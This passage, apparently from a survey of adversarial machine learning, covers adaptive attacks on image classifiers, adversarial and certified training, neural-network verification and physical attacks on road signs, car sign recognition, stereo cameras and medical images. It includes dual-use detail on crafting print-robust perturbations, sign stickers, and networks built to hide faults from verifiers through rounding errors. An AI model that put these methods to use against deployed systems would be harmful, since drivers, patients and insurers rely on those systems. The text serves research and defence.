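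The inventors' own adaptive tests had failed for several reasons. Many reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adjusting it to the new one. Others maximised a quantity that was a poor guide to success, so even a perfect search might not have fooled the network. Tramèr and colleagues usually did better with simpler attacks. They applied gradient descent to the whole defence, or to the one part that mattered, and added complications only when this didn't work. Where the gradient was useless, they sometimes used the query attacks described earlier.

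Some researchers have concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly contradicts this by describing a program that assembles attacks from components of earlier ones. The researchers compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 defences. It found 3.0 to 50.8 per cent more adversarial examples for ten of them, and did about as well or better on the rest. But people had invented the components while breaking earlier defences by hand, so a defence based on a new idea may still need a human attacker.

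A recent entry on RobustBench shows why a standard test isn't enough. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a modification called MeanSparse seemed to raise the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 42.67 to 44.78 per cent under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced the accuracy to 42.25 per cent, slightly below the original figure.

### Adversarial training as a contest

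Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the worst possible to each image:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The symbols mean the same as in the FGSM formula, and δ is the attacker's change. Finding the exact maximum is usually too hard, so the defender approximates it with an attack such as PGD. The defender attacks a batch of training images, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats with the next batch. Each attack targets the current weights, so the network can't simply memorise one fixed set of adversarial examples.

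A linear classifier with two inputs shows how adversarial training alters what a network learns. Suppose the "yes" examples are all at (1, 0.2), the "no" examples are at (−1, −0.2), and the logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Ordinary training makes both weights positive, because both inputs help to separate the classes. An attacker who can change each input by up to ε = 0.3 can move a "yes" example to (0.7, −0.1), where the logit is 0.7w₁ − 0.1w₂. A positive w₂ therefore increases the loss, and a negative w₂ of the same size increases it more, because the attacker would then raise the second input to 0.5. Adversarial training drives w₂ towards zero, so the classifier stops using what Ilyas and colleagues would call a useful but non-robust feature.

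The first large success came from training on FGSM examples, which cut the maxout network's error on such examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The training also cut the error of an enlarged version of the network on ordinary digits from 1.14 to about 0.78 per cent. But when the trained network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent.

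Training on random noise gave almost no protection. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained one network on digits after moving each pixel up or down by ε at random, and another after changing each pixel by a random amount up to ε. The error rates under FGSM were 86.2 and 90.4 per cent, about the same as without any defence. Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, so noise hardly ever produces an input that is difficult in the way an adversarial example is.

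### Why one step wasn't enough

The defended network was less protected than the fall to 17.9 per cent suggested. Examples transferred from an undefended network fooled it slightly more often than examples computed on the defended network itself, which is a sign of gradient masking. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD.

A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples in two ways. It can move the boundary between classes further from the image, which is what the defender wants, or it can change the gradient at the image so that FGSM's single step no longer produces a wrong answer. The tiny ReLU network from earlier is an example of the second. At the input (0.4, 0.6), FGSM lands on a point that the network still classifies correctly. Training on that point would correct almost nothing, although another point within the budget fools the network.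 PGD with random starts computes gradients at many points around the image, so a misleading gradient at one of them offers little protection.

Later defences had the same problem. One of the two that survived the 2018 review used mainly one-step examples in training to save time. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 16 per cent at ε = 0.015, compared with over 70 per cent for training with PGD. Tramèr and colleagues found that several new defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

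Newer one-step methods do much better when the budget is small. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares ten-step training with a one-step method that adds random noise first. On CIFAR-100, the one-step method reached a robust accuracy of 22.7 per cent at ε = 8/255, about one percentage point below ten-step training. At 32/255 its accuracy fell to zero, while ten-step training kept 4.1 per cent, which is also too low to be much use.

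### Protection under one norm only

On MNIST, training with PGD seemed to nearly solve the problem. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 still classified 89.3 per cent of the test digits correctly when attacked with PGD. Schott and colleagues objected in 2018 that the network was robust only under the ℓ∞ norm, which its training had used.

The objection is plausible. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 nearly undoes a change of 0.3, and a network can learn to do something similar, but neither stops an attacker who turns a few pixels from black to white. Changing 16 pixels, which was enough on average to fool Carlini and Wagner's undefended network, has an ℓ₂ length of at most 4, while moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 has a length of 8.4. The attacker can therefore make a change that is much smaller by this measure but that the defender did not prepare for.

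The objection applies beyond MNIST. Athalye and his co-authors note that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited protection under other norms, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists this limitation among the main weaknesses of adversarial training. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a worst-case gap between norms that averaged 23.5 percentage points across ten robust CIFAR-10 networks, though the ten didn't include the strongest ones available. A defender who doesn't know what kind of change to expect shouldn't rely on a score for one norm.

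### The best results so far

The usual test on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 3 per cent of its range. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) achieved the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 74 per cent, with a very large network described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that network first on RobustBench. The previous record-holder got 71.07 per cent right under attack and 93.27 per cent right on unaltered photographs, according to an older RobustBench table copied into *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website. The best ordinary networks get nearly 100 per cent of unaltered photographs right, so the defence also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking.

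Bartoldson and his colleagues trained their network on 300 million artificial images, although CIFAR-10 itself has only 60,000 photographs. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, an enormous number for such a simple task. This is partly because they attacked every training image in ten steps, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

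More computing power alone is unlikely to bring networks up to human performance. The researchers trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and predicted from the results that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. They also predicted that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful chips available in 2024. An extrapolation over nine powers of ten is uncertain, but even a large error would leave human performance far out of reach.

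People also score only about 90 per cent on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images AutoAttack had produced against their best network, and estimated that about one altered image in ten no longer matched its original label. Some of the network's apparent errors are therefore not errors, because the right answer has changed. The study was small, but it suggests that the network's 74 per cent should be compared with a ceiling of about 90 per cent instead of 100.

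Robust accuracy has risen slowly since 2018, from the 47 per cent that Athalye and his co-authors measured to 74 per cent at almost the same budget. That record stood from 2024 into 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 CIFAR-10 networks for this test from RobustBench, and none is newer than 2024. The pause may reflect declining interest as well as the difficulty of the problem, since many researchers have moved on to language models.

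Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that resistance to small, bounded changes remains "largely unsolved" after a decade of work, even though the problem is unusually clear, with a numerical limit on the changes and errors that anyone can count. They consider language models harder to defend because researchers have no agreed limit on what an attacker may write and often can't say exactly what counts as a successful attack.

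Their verdict on image classifiers is fair, because the best defence still fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 photographs. They also point out that resisting bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient for security, since a real attacker need not stay within the bound. Even so, they recommend that researchers trying to understand the weakness keep working on such narrow problems, where they can measure whether a defence helps.

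## Proving that a small network cannot be fooled

Even if every known attack on a network fails, a better one may succeed. For a stated set of inputs, verification can either prove that none of them changes the network's answer or find one that does. It works best on small networks, because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces and a small one has few enough for a computer to search.

### Failed attacks and proofs

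On the tiny ReLU network, FGSM and PGD started from the original input both missed an adversarial example that random starts would find, but on a larger network even a million random starts could miss one.

Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within the attacker's budget can alter the classification.

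In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that runs PGD and declares the network safe whenever the attack fails is complete, because PGD can't find adversarial examples where none exist, but it isn't sound.

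For a two-class linear classifier, the earlier formula gives the most that any change within the budget can lower the logit, so no search is needed. In the earlier example with 784 inputs, this proves that no change within the budget can flip the answer when ε is below 0.051. The formula does not apply to a network with a hidden layer.

### Bounds for the tiny network

The tiny network correctly outputs "yes" at (0.6, 0.4), because z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 is positive there. With ε = 0.1, x₁ can range from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5.

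The quickest way to bound z is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does the first unit's output.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does the second unit's output.
3. z is therefore at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.1.

This lower bound is negative, so it doesn't prove that the network can't be fooled. It isn't a counterexample either, because no single input produces both unit outputs. The first unit outputs 0.8 only when x₁ is 0.5, and the second outputs 0.4 only when x₁ is 0.7.

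Treating the second unit's on and off cases separately gives the exact minimum of z. The first unit is on for every allowed input. When the second is on too, z = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.1, which is lowest at (0.7, 0.3), where it equals 0.1. The second unit can be off only if x₁ is no larger than x₂, which happens only at (0.5, 0.5), where z is 0.9. The true minimum is therefore 0.1, so the answer "yes" is safe. With ε = 0.15 it is not safe, because the allowed inputs include the adversarial example found earlier at (0.75, 0.25).

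A verifier can split the inputs instead of the units. If it cuts the range of x₁ at 0.6 and 0.65, interval arithmetic gives lower bounds of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05 on the three parts, which proves the same result. This method suits networks with few inputs, because halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image even once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ parts.

### Searching the pieces exactly

Every ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n of them has at most 2ⁿ on/off combinations. Within each combination the network is linear, and standard software can quickly find its lowest output. The tiny network has at most four combinations. A network with 20 units has up to about a million, and one with 300 could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

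Most of these combinations never occur within a small budget. If a unit's input stays positive for every allowed change, as the first unit's did above, the verifier can skip the case in which the unit is off. Exact solvers depend on ruling out cases this way. Mixed-integer programming, a common exact method, gives each remaining unit a variable that must be 0 or 1 and searches over those variables.

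*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapts the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems. Simplex starts with trial values and repeatedly corrects any that break a limit. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allows an output that doesn't match its input. It corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into on and off cases only after correcting it five times. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, so if it finds none in any case, the property holds.

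Reluplex is meant to be both sound and complete, but its running time is unpredictable. Katz and his co-authors proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Before Reluplex, tools designed for the task could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

### Networks that steer aircraft

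Katz and his colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Developers had first stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes.

Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Each of the 45 networks covers a different combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

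Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so errors could lie between the simulated cases. Reluplex checked whole regions of inputs:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time for finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
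| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | all proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | none |
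| 8. With a large vertical separation, the advice after "weak left" is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

Properties 6, 9 and 10 each concerned one network, and Reluplex proved them in 5.5 to 50 hours. For property 1, Reluplex split cases about 1.5 million times across the 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

When a verifier finds an input that breaks a rule, people still have to decide whether the rule was right. The violation of property 8 was a real fault. The network's advice differed from the original table's, as it already had in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away.

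The researchers also looked for adversarial examples around five inputs to one network, using an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each input value. At three of the inputs, they proved that no change of up to 0.1 could alter the advice. The other two were safe up to 0.025, but Reluplex found adversarial examples at 0.05. Proofs took much longer at larger limits. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

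### Bounding first and branching when necessary

Newer verifiers avoid most of the splitting by computing better bounds. Take the tiny network at (0.4, 0.6) with ε = 0.3. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound for z of −0.5. The second unit's input, s = x₁ − x₂, lies between −0.8 and 0.4, and over that range ReLU(s) is never above the straight line (s + 0.8)/3. Replacing the unit with this line gives

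z ≥ x₁/3 + 5x₂/3 − 0.63

The right-hand side is lowest at (0.1, 0.3), where it is about −0.1. The bound is better because it accounts for how both units depend on the same inputs, but it still doesn't prove that the answer is safe.

The verifier then branches on the second unit. If the unit is on, z is at least 0.1, and if it is off, z is at least 0.3, so the answer is safe in both cases. In a larger network, the verifier splits one unit at a time, computes new bounds for both cases, and drops any case whose bound is already positive. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, and enough branching makes it complete. Graphics processors can work on many cases at once.

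Results from VNN-COMP, an annual competition, give an idea of how much branching helps. One test set uses networks with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 units, which classify sentences that another program has turned into numbers. For each sentence, the designers took the smallest box containing several rewordings of it and asked whether the network gives the right class everywhere in the box. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that two tools that use branching settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool, which runs PGD and then propagates bounds without branching, found the same number of counterexamples but only 161 proofs.

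These networks had 662 violations even after adversarial training with PGD. An attacker who must write real sentences may not be able to use all of them, because a box can contain points that don't correspond to any sentence.

### Results of the 2026 competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025, when the main track had 16 sets of problems. The 2026 main track had 24 sets and 3,373 problems, and 13 tools took part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branching, settled 3,164 of the problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The designers of several sets had removed the easiest cases, so this figure isn't a success rate for networks in general.

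The ACAS Xu problems have become easy. The 2026 competition tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding violations in the other 47. Most problems took these tools a few seconds, whereas Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours for each proof of property 1. Better hardware accounts for some of the difference. The published results appear to follow the order of the properties. If they do, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to property 7 in 0.37 seconds.

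Image classifiers remain harder to verify. One set of 180 problems uses networks with seven layers of 250 units, trained on handwritten digits, house numbers or CIFAR-10 photographs. With about 30 seconds per problem, the best tools found 25 proofs and 127 counterexamples, leaving 28 problems open. Another set uses traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights and allows changes of 1 to 15 grey levels per pixel. No tool proved any of its 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

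A large network can be easier to verify than a small one if the attacker is allowed to change less of the input. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but in some of those properties the attacker could change only one pixel.

The competition also shows that verifiers make mistakes. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on problems built to test whether verifiers overlook hidden counterexamples. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for violations, and can declare a property true when it finds none. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", and the organisers counted two of its answers as wrong.

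When one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers can run the network on the counterexample to test the claim. They can't check a proof this way if no tool reports a counterexample. A longer-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

### Training a network to be provable

If a verifier can't prove that a network is safe, changing the network may help. Suppose the weight of the second unit in the tiny network were −1.5 instead of −2. At (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.1, interval arithmetic would then give a lower bound of 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1, which proves the answer safe without any splitting.

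Certified training searches for weights that make it possible to prove the network can't be fooled. Adversarial training relies on an attack, which may miss the worst input. Certified training computes an upper bound on the loss over all inputs within the attacker's budget, usually by interval arithmetic, and adjusts the weights to lower that bound. This training doesn't itself certify the network, so a verifier still has to check each image.

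Ladner and his co-authors report results for networks trained with one of these methods, MTL-IBP, which combines the bound with an ordinary attack. They are convolutional networks, larger than the digit networks discussed earlier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images:

| CIFAR-10 network | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
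| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Networks with this guarantee are less accurate. At the larger budget, they misclassify more than four in ten unaltered photographs, whereas the best adversarially trained network gets 74 per cent right even under AutoAttack. A new attack could lower that 74 per cent, but if the verifier is correct, the guaranteed networks will get at least 35.5 per cent right under any attack within the budget.

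At the smaller budget, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it may be harder to verify rather than easier to fool. If all the unsettled images turned out to be safe, its figure would rise to 74.6 per cent, compared with 72.6 for the narrower one. Across these four networks and two others, the runs that ended without an answer took about 35 days of computing time.

### Guarantees from random noise

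Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without examining the network's weights. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and outputs the class that the network chooses most often. The noise follows a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ in every pixel. If the network calls a noisy copy a 3 with probability p, and p is more than one half, the smoothed answer stays 3 for every change with an ℓ₂ length below

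σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a normally distributed variable falls with probability p. The formula comes from the worst case, a linear classifier whose boundary is exactly this distance from the image. Changing the image by that distance can put it on the boundary, where half of its noisy copies fall on each side. For any other classifier with the same p, it takes at least as large a change to alter the smoothed answer.

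With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.58. For comparison, the smallest changes that Carlini and Wagner found for their undefended digit network averaged 1.36 in length. The guarantee is weaker under an ℓ∞ budget, because changing all 784 pixels by 0.021 each amounts to a distance of 0.58.

The defender can't compute p exactly, so must estimate it from samples. If the network answers 3 for all of 1,000 noisy copies, the defender can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993, which guarantees a distance of 0.62. With 100,000 copies that all give the same answer, the guaranteed distance rises to 0.95.

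The method works on networks of any size, but it needs thousands of runs per image, and each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network. The noise also lowers accuracy, particularly if the defender chooses a large σ to guarantee a larger distance.

### What the property leaves out

A proof for the tiny network at ε = 0.1 does not cover ε = 0.15. For an image classifier, a proof also covers only one image. Certified accuracy on 10,000 test images suggests how often new images from the same source will be safe, but the user has to run the verifier on each new image to know whether it is safe.

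Such a proof doesn't show that the answer is right either, because a network can give the same wrong answer for every change within the budget. ACAS Xu is unusual because people could state the right advice for a whole region of inputs, such as every case with an intruder directly ahead. Nobody can write a similar rule for which images show a 7. Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs concern individual pieces of advice, and Katz and his colleagues leave it to future work to verify that following the advice avoids collisions.

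Proofs can also cover changes other than small adjustments to each pixel. In one set of competition problems, the task was to determine whether an MNIST classifier still recognizes a digit correctly after someone has slanted it. The designers expressed this by attaching a second network that generates slanted versions of the digit. Several tools settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the slanted digits that the second network can produce.

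### Rounding errors

Most proofs describe a network that calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round, so the order of a calculation can change its result. A computer that keeps four significant digits calculates 10,000 + 1 − 10,000 as 0, because it rounds 10,001 to 10,000, but it calculates 10,000 − 10,000 + 1 as 1. Real hardware keeps more digits but still rounds, and the order can vary with the processor, the software or the number of images processed at once.

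Verifiers also make rounding errors. Reluplex checks its accumulated error at regular intervals and repairs its calculations if the error is too large, but Katz and his co-authors acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed an efficient search for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's results for a pretrained network. They also constructed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results.

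Szász and his colleagues showed that the problem remains even when a verifier correctly bounds the network's outputs in exact arithmetic. They built digit-recognition networks that behaved normally on some combinations of hardware and software but misclassified nearly every image on others. Every verifier they tested failed to detect the fault in some of these networks. An attacker who supplies a network could therefore hide a fault that appears only on the customer's machine.

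An honestly trained network is at much less risk, because rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when an output is very close to the boundary. In the tiny network at ε = 0.1, the lowest value of z is 0.1, and rounding on ordinary hardware would change it by less than a millionth. The VNN-COMP organisers still had to handle borderline cases, because in earlier years they had allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples. In principle, one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted it. Since 2026, a counterexample has overruled a proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance.

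Szász and his co-authors say that bound propagation would be sound in practice if it followed the exact order, precision and rounding rules of the device that runs the network, and if that device always calculated the same way. These conditions should be easier to meet for a small network on a single simple processor than for a large one on a graphics processor, where the order of operations can vary from run to run.

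## Attacks on roads, in medicine and in malware detection

Researchers have fooled neural networks with printed photographs, stickers on road signs, altered heart recordings and edited files. Most of these experiments tested only a classifier, and attacks on finished products have had mixed results. Nearly all attacks on the sign-recognition systems in four recent cars failed, but changing 13 bytes of a file was usually enough to fool a network that Gmail used to help detect malware. Criminals evade such systems too, though the evidence so far suggests they use simpler methods than gradient-based attacks.

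### Printed photographs

In the experiments on digits, the attacker could set every pixel to an exact value, but an attacker who has to go through a camera can't, because the printer, lighting and angle all change the pixels. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how many adversarial examples still fool a network after being printed and photographed. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with about 24 million parameters, and had access to its weights. They printed the altered images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, without carefully controlling the lighting or angle. Software then cropped each image out of the photo, and the network classified it.

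The researchers compared FGSM with two attacks that take many small steps. One of these raises the loss for the right answer, and the other aims at whichever class the network considers least likely. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. With changes of up to 16 levels out of 255, the network's accuracy was:

| Attack | Altered image files | Photos of altered prints | Photos of unaltered prints |
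|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Repeated steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Printing barely reduced FGSM's effectiveness, but the attack that worked best on image files worked worst on paper. Kurakin and his co-authors suggest that the repeated attacks depend on finer adjustments, which printing and photographing destroy. With pixel changes of up to 4 levels out of 255, the attack aimed at the least likely class had practically no effect on the photos.

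An attacker can do better by choosing which images to print. The researchers selected FGSM-altered images whose digital files the network had already misclassified with high confidence. At 16 levels, the network correctly classified only 5.1 per cent of the photos of these prints. The researchers also fooled a phone app that ran a different network, without using its weights, but they demonstrated this with only a few prints and gave no success rate.

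*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a similar experiment with a newer phone, in which plain FGSM and PGD failed because printing destroyed their changes. The different equipment may explain the disagreement about FGSM. The researchers then made the attack account for the printer and camera. It measured the loss on real photos of the prints but computed the gradient as if printing and photographing left the image unchanged. Athalye and colleagues used a similar approximation in their attacks on defences. In many cases the new attack cut accuracy on the photos to zero, with changes of 16 levels or less. The same images worked poorly as attacks when given to the network as files, because they had been optimised for print.

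### Stickers on a stop sign

A road sign is harder to attack than a sheet of paper because a car's camera captures it from many distances and angles, and the attacker can't alter the background. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked a small network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It classified 17 kinds of American road sign with 91 per cent accuracy on its test images. The researchers had its weights and wanted it to classify a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. They tried to make their changes to the sign look like ordinary graffiti or wear.

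The researchers searched for a single pattern that worked well on average over many pictures, rather than the best change for one. The pictures included real photographs taken from different positions and copies with artificial changes in brightness and framing. The search also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

They photographed the altered signs at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. They also filmed some of them from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. The last row of the table is for a second network, trained mostly on German signs, which was 95.7 per cent accurate. The attack aimed to make this network read the sign as a speed limit of 80.

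| Change to the stop sign | Success when stationary | Success when driving |
|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers like abstract art | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers like written graffiti | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers, second network | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, the small network assigned the stop sign with abstract stickers a probability of 0.37 for a speed limit sign and 0.31 for a stop sign. A slightly different sticker or camera might have reversed the result.

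The researchers also cropped every picture by hand to match the images they had used to design the stickers. When they cropped partly at random, the abstract stickers made the small network give a wrong answer 90 per cent of the time, and the chosen wrong answer 70 per cent of the time. A car can't rely on cropping by hand, so it needs a detector, a network that finds the sign in the whole camera view. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection. Eykholt and his colleagues answer that an improved version of their attack did fool one detector, YOLO. Their figures of 84.8 and 100 per cent still apply only to a classifier that receives a well-cropped sign.

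### Sign recognition in four cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, made without access to the system's network. One car is a small sample, so for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent models from brands that sell well in the United States. The design and size of the networks in these cars are trade secrets, so the researchers computed their stickers on two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

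The researchers used three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, to try to make the cars miss a stop sign or a 25-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to show the sign to the driver when it should have. The test therefore covered the whole recognition system, from the camera to the display, but not the brakes or steering.

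The researchers ran 30 tests, covering every combination of three attacks, two public detectors and five pairings of car and sign, and ran each test three times. The attack succeeded every time in two tests and failed every time in the other 28. Both successes were against the same car reading stop signs, and that car still recognised speed limit signs. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with the 51.6 per cent average that the attacks' inventors had reported for transfer between research networks.

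Attacks with higher published transfer rates did not always work better on the cars. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had fooled a commercial car with it. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues, with a rate of 18.9 per cent, was one of the two that worked.

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second. The cars kept it even when the researchers then hid the sign for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past its position. This probably explains many of the failures, because an attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it. Making the car detect a sign that isn't there takes only one success.

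The difference can be large. If the car has ten independent chances to read a sign, stickers that hide the sign 90 per cent of the time will hide it all ten times with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. A fake sign that fools the car only 10 per cent of the time will fool it at least once in ten chances with a probability of 65 per cent. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some hiding attacks that had seemed to work 50 to 90 per cent of the time succeeded at most 6.6 per cent of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

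The result is good news for drivers, but three runs per test can't rule out attacks that work occasionally. An attack that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. The cars also moved at only 5 miles an hour, which gave their systems more time to recognize each sign than they would have in traffic. The researchers claim that their results cover at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this is too strong. The figure counts every car sold by five brands, though they tested four models and cars of the same brand may not all use the same system.

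### Stripes, sunlight and headlights

Some attacks on vehicles don't depend on a network's weights. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a news release from September, describes an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two pictures taken side by side. The system finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted, which is farther for nearer objects.

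Repeated patterns make the matching ambiguous. Suppose an object 15 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between the two pictures. If its stripes repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 30 pixels matches just as well, and the system may calculate a distance of only 10 metres. A shift of 10 pixels also matches, and would put the object at 30 metres.

Sara Rampazzi and her team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made a self-driving vehicle's perception system underestimate the distance to part of the first vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks, so the networks' weakness seems to come from the method of measuring distance. A fence can have the same effect without any attacker. The release gives no success rates or network sizes, and the full study is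 due at a conference in November.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) collects many other physical attacks. In one, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80. In another, patches that look harmless by day caused errors at night when headlights lit them up. A third used a dirty-looking patch on the road to make a lane-keeping system steer left. Similar attacks exist for laser scanners and systems that combine them with cameras.

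The survey sorts attacks on vehicle vision into eight kinds and compares what each requires of the attacker. Changing the input can require only low to medium capability, such as a clear line of sight to the vehicle, whereas tampering with training data generally requires privileged access. Gupta and Passerone add that an attacker can copy a cheap physical object and use it in many places. That is true of placing the object, but designing one that works on an unknown car is harder. Most of the attacks they list target research networks or simulators, and Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that many would fail on cars sold to the public.

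### Medical recordings and images

A clinic controls the image files it sends, so its alterations wouldn't have to survive being printed or photographed. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson et al., 2019) identifies billing as a possible motive for altering them. An insurer may ask for an image before it pays for a procedure, and may use a network to check the image. A dishonest clinic could then alter a picture of a harmless mole so that the network classifies it as cancerous.

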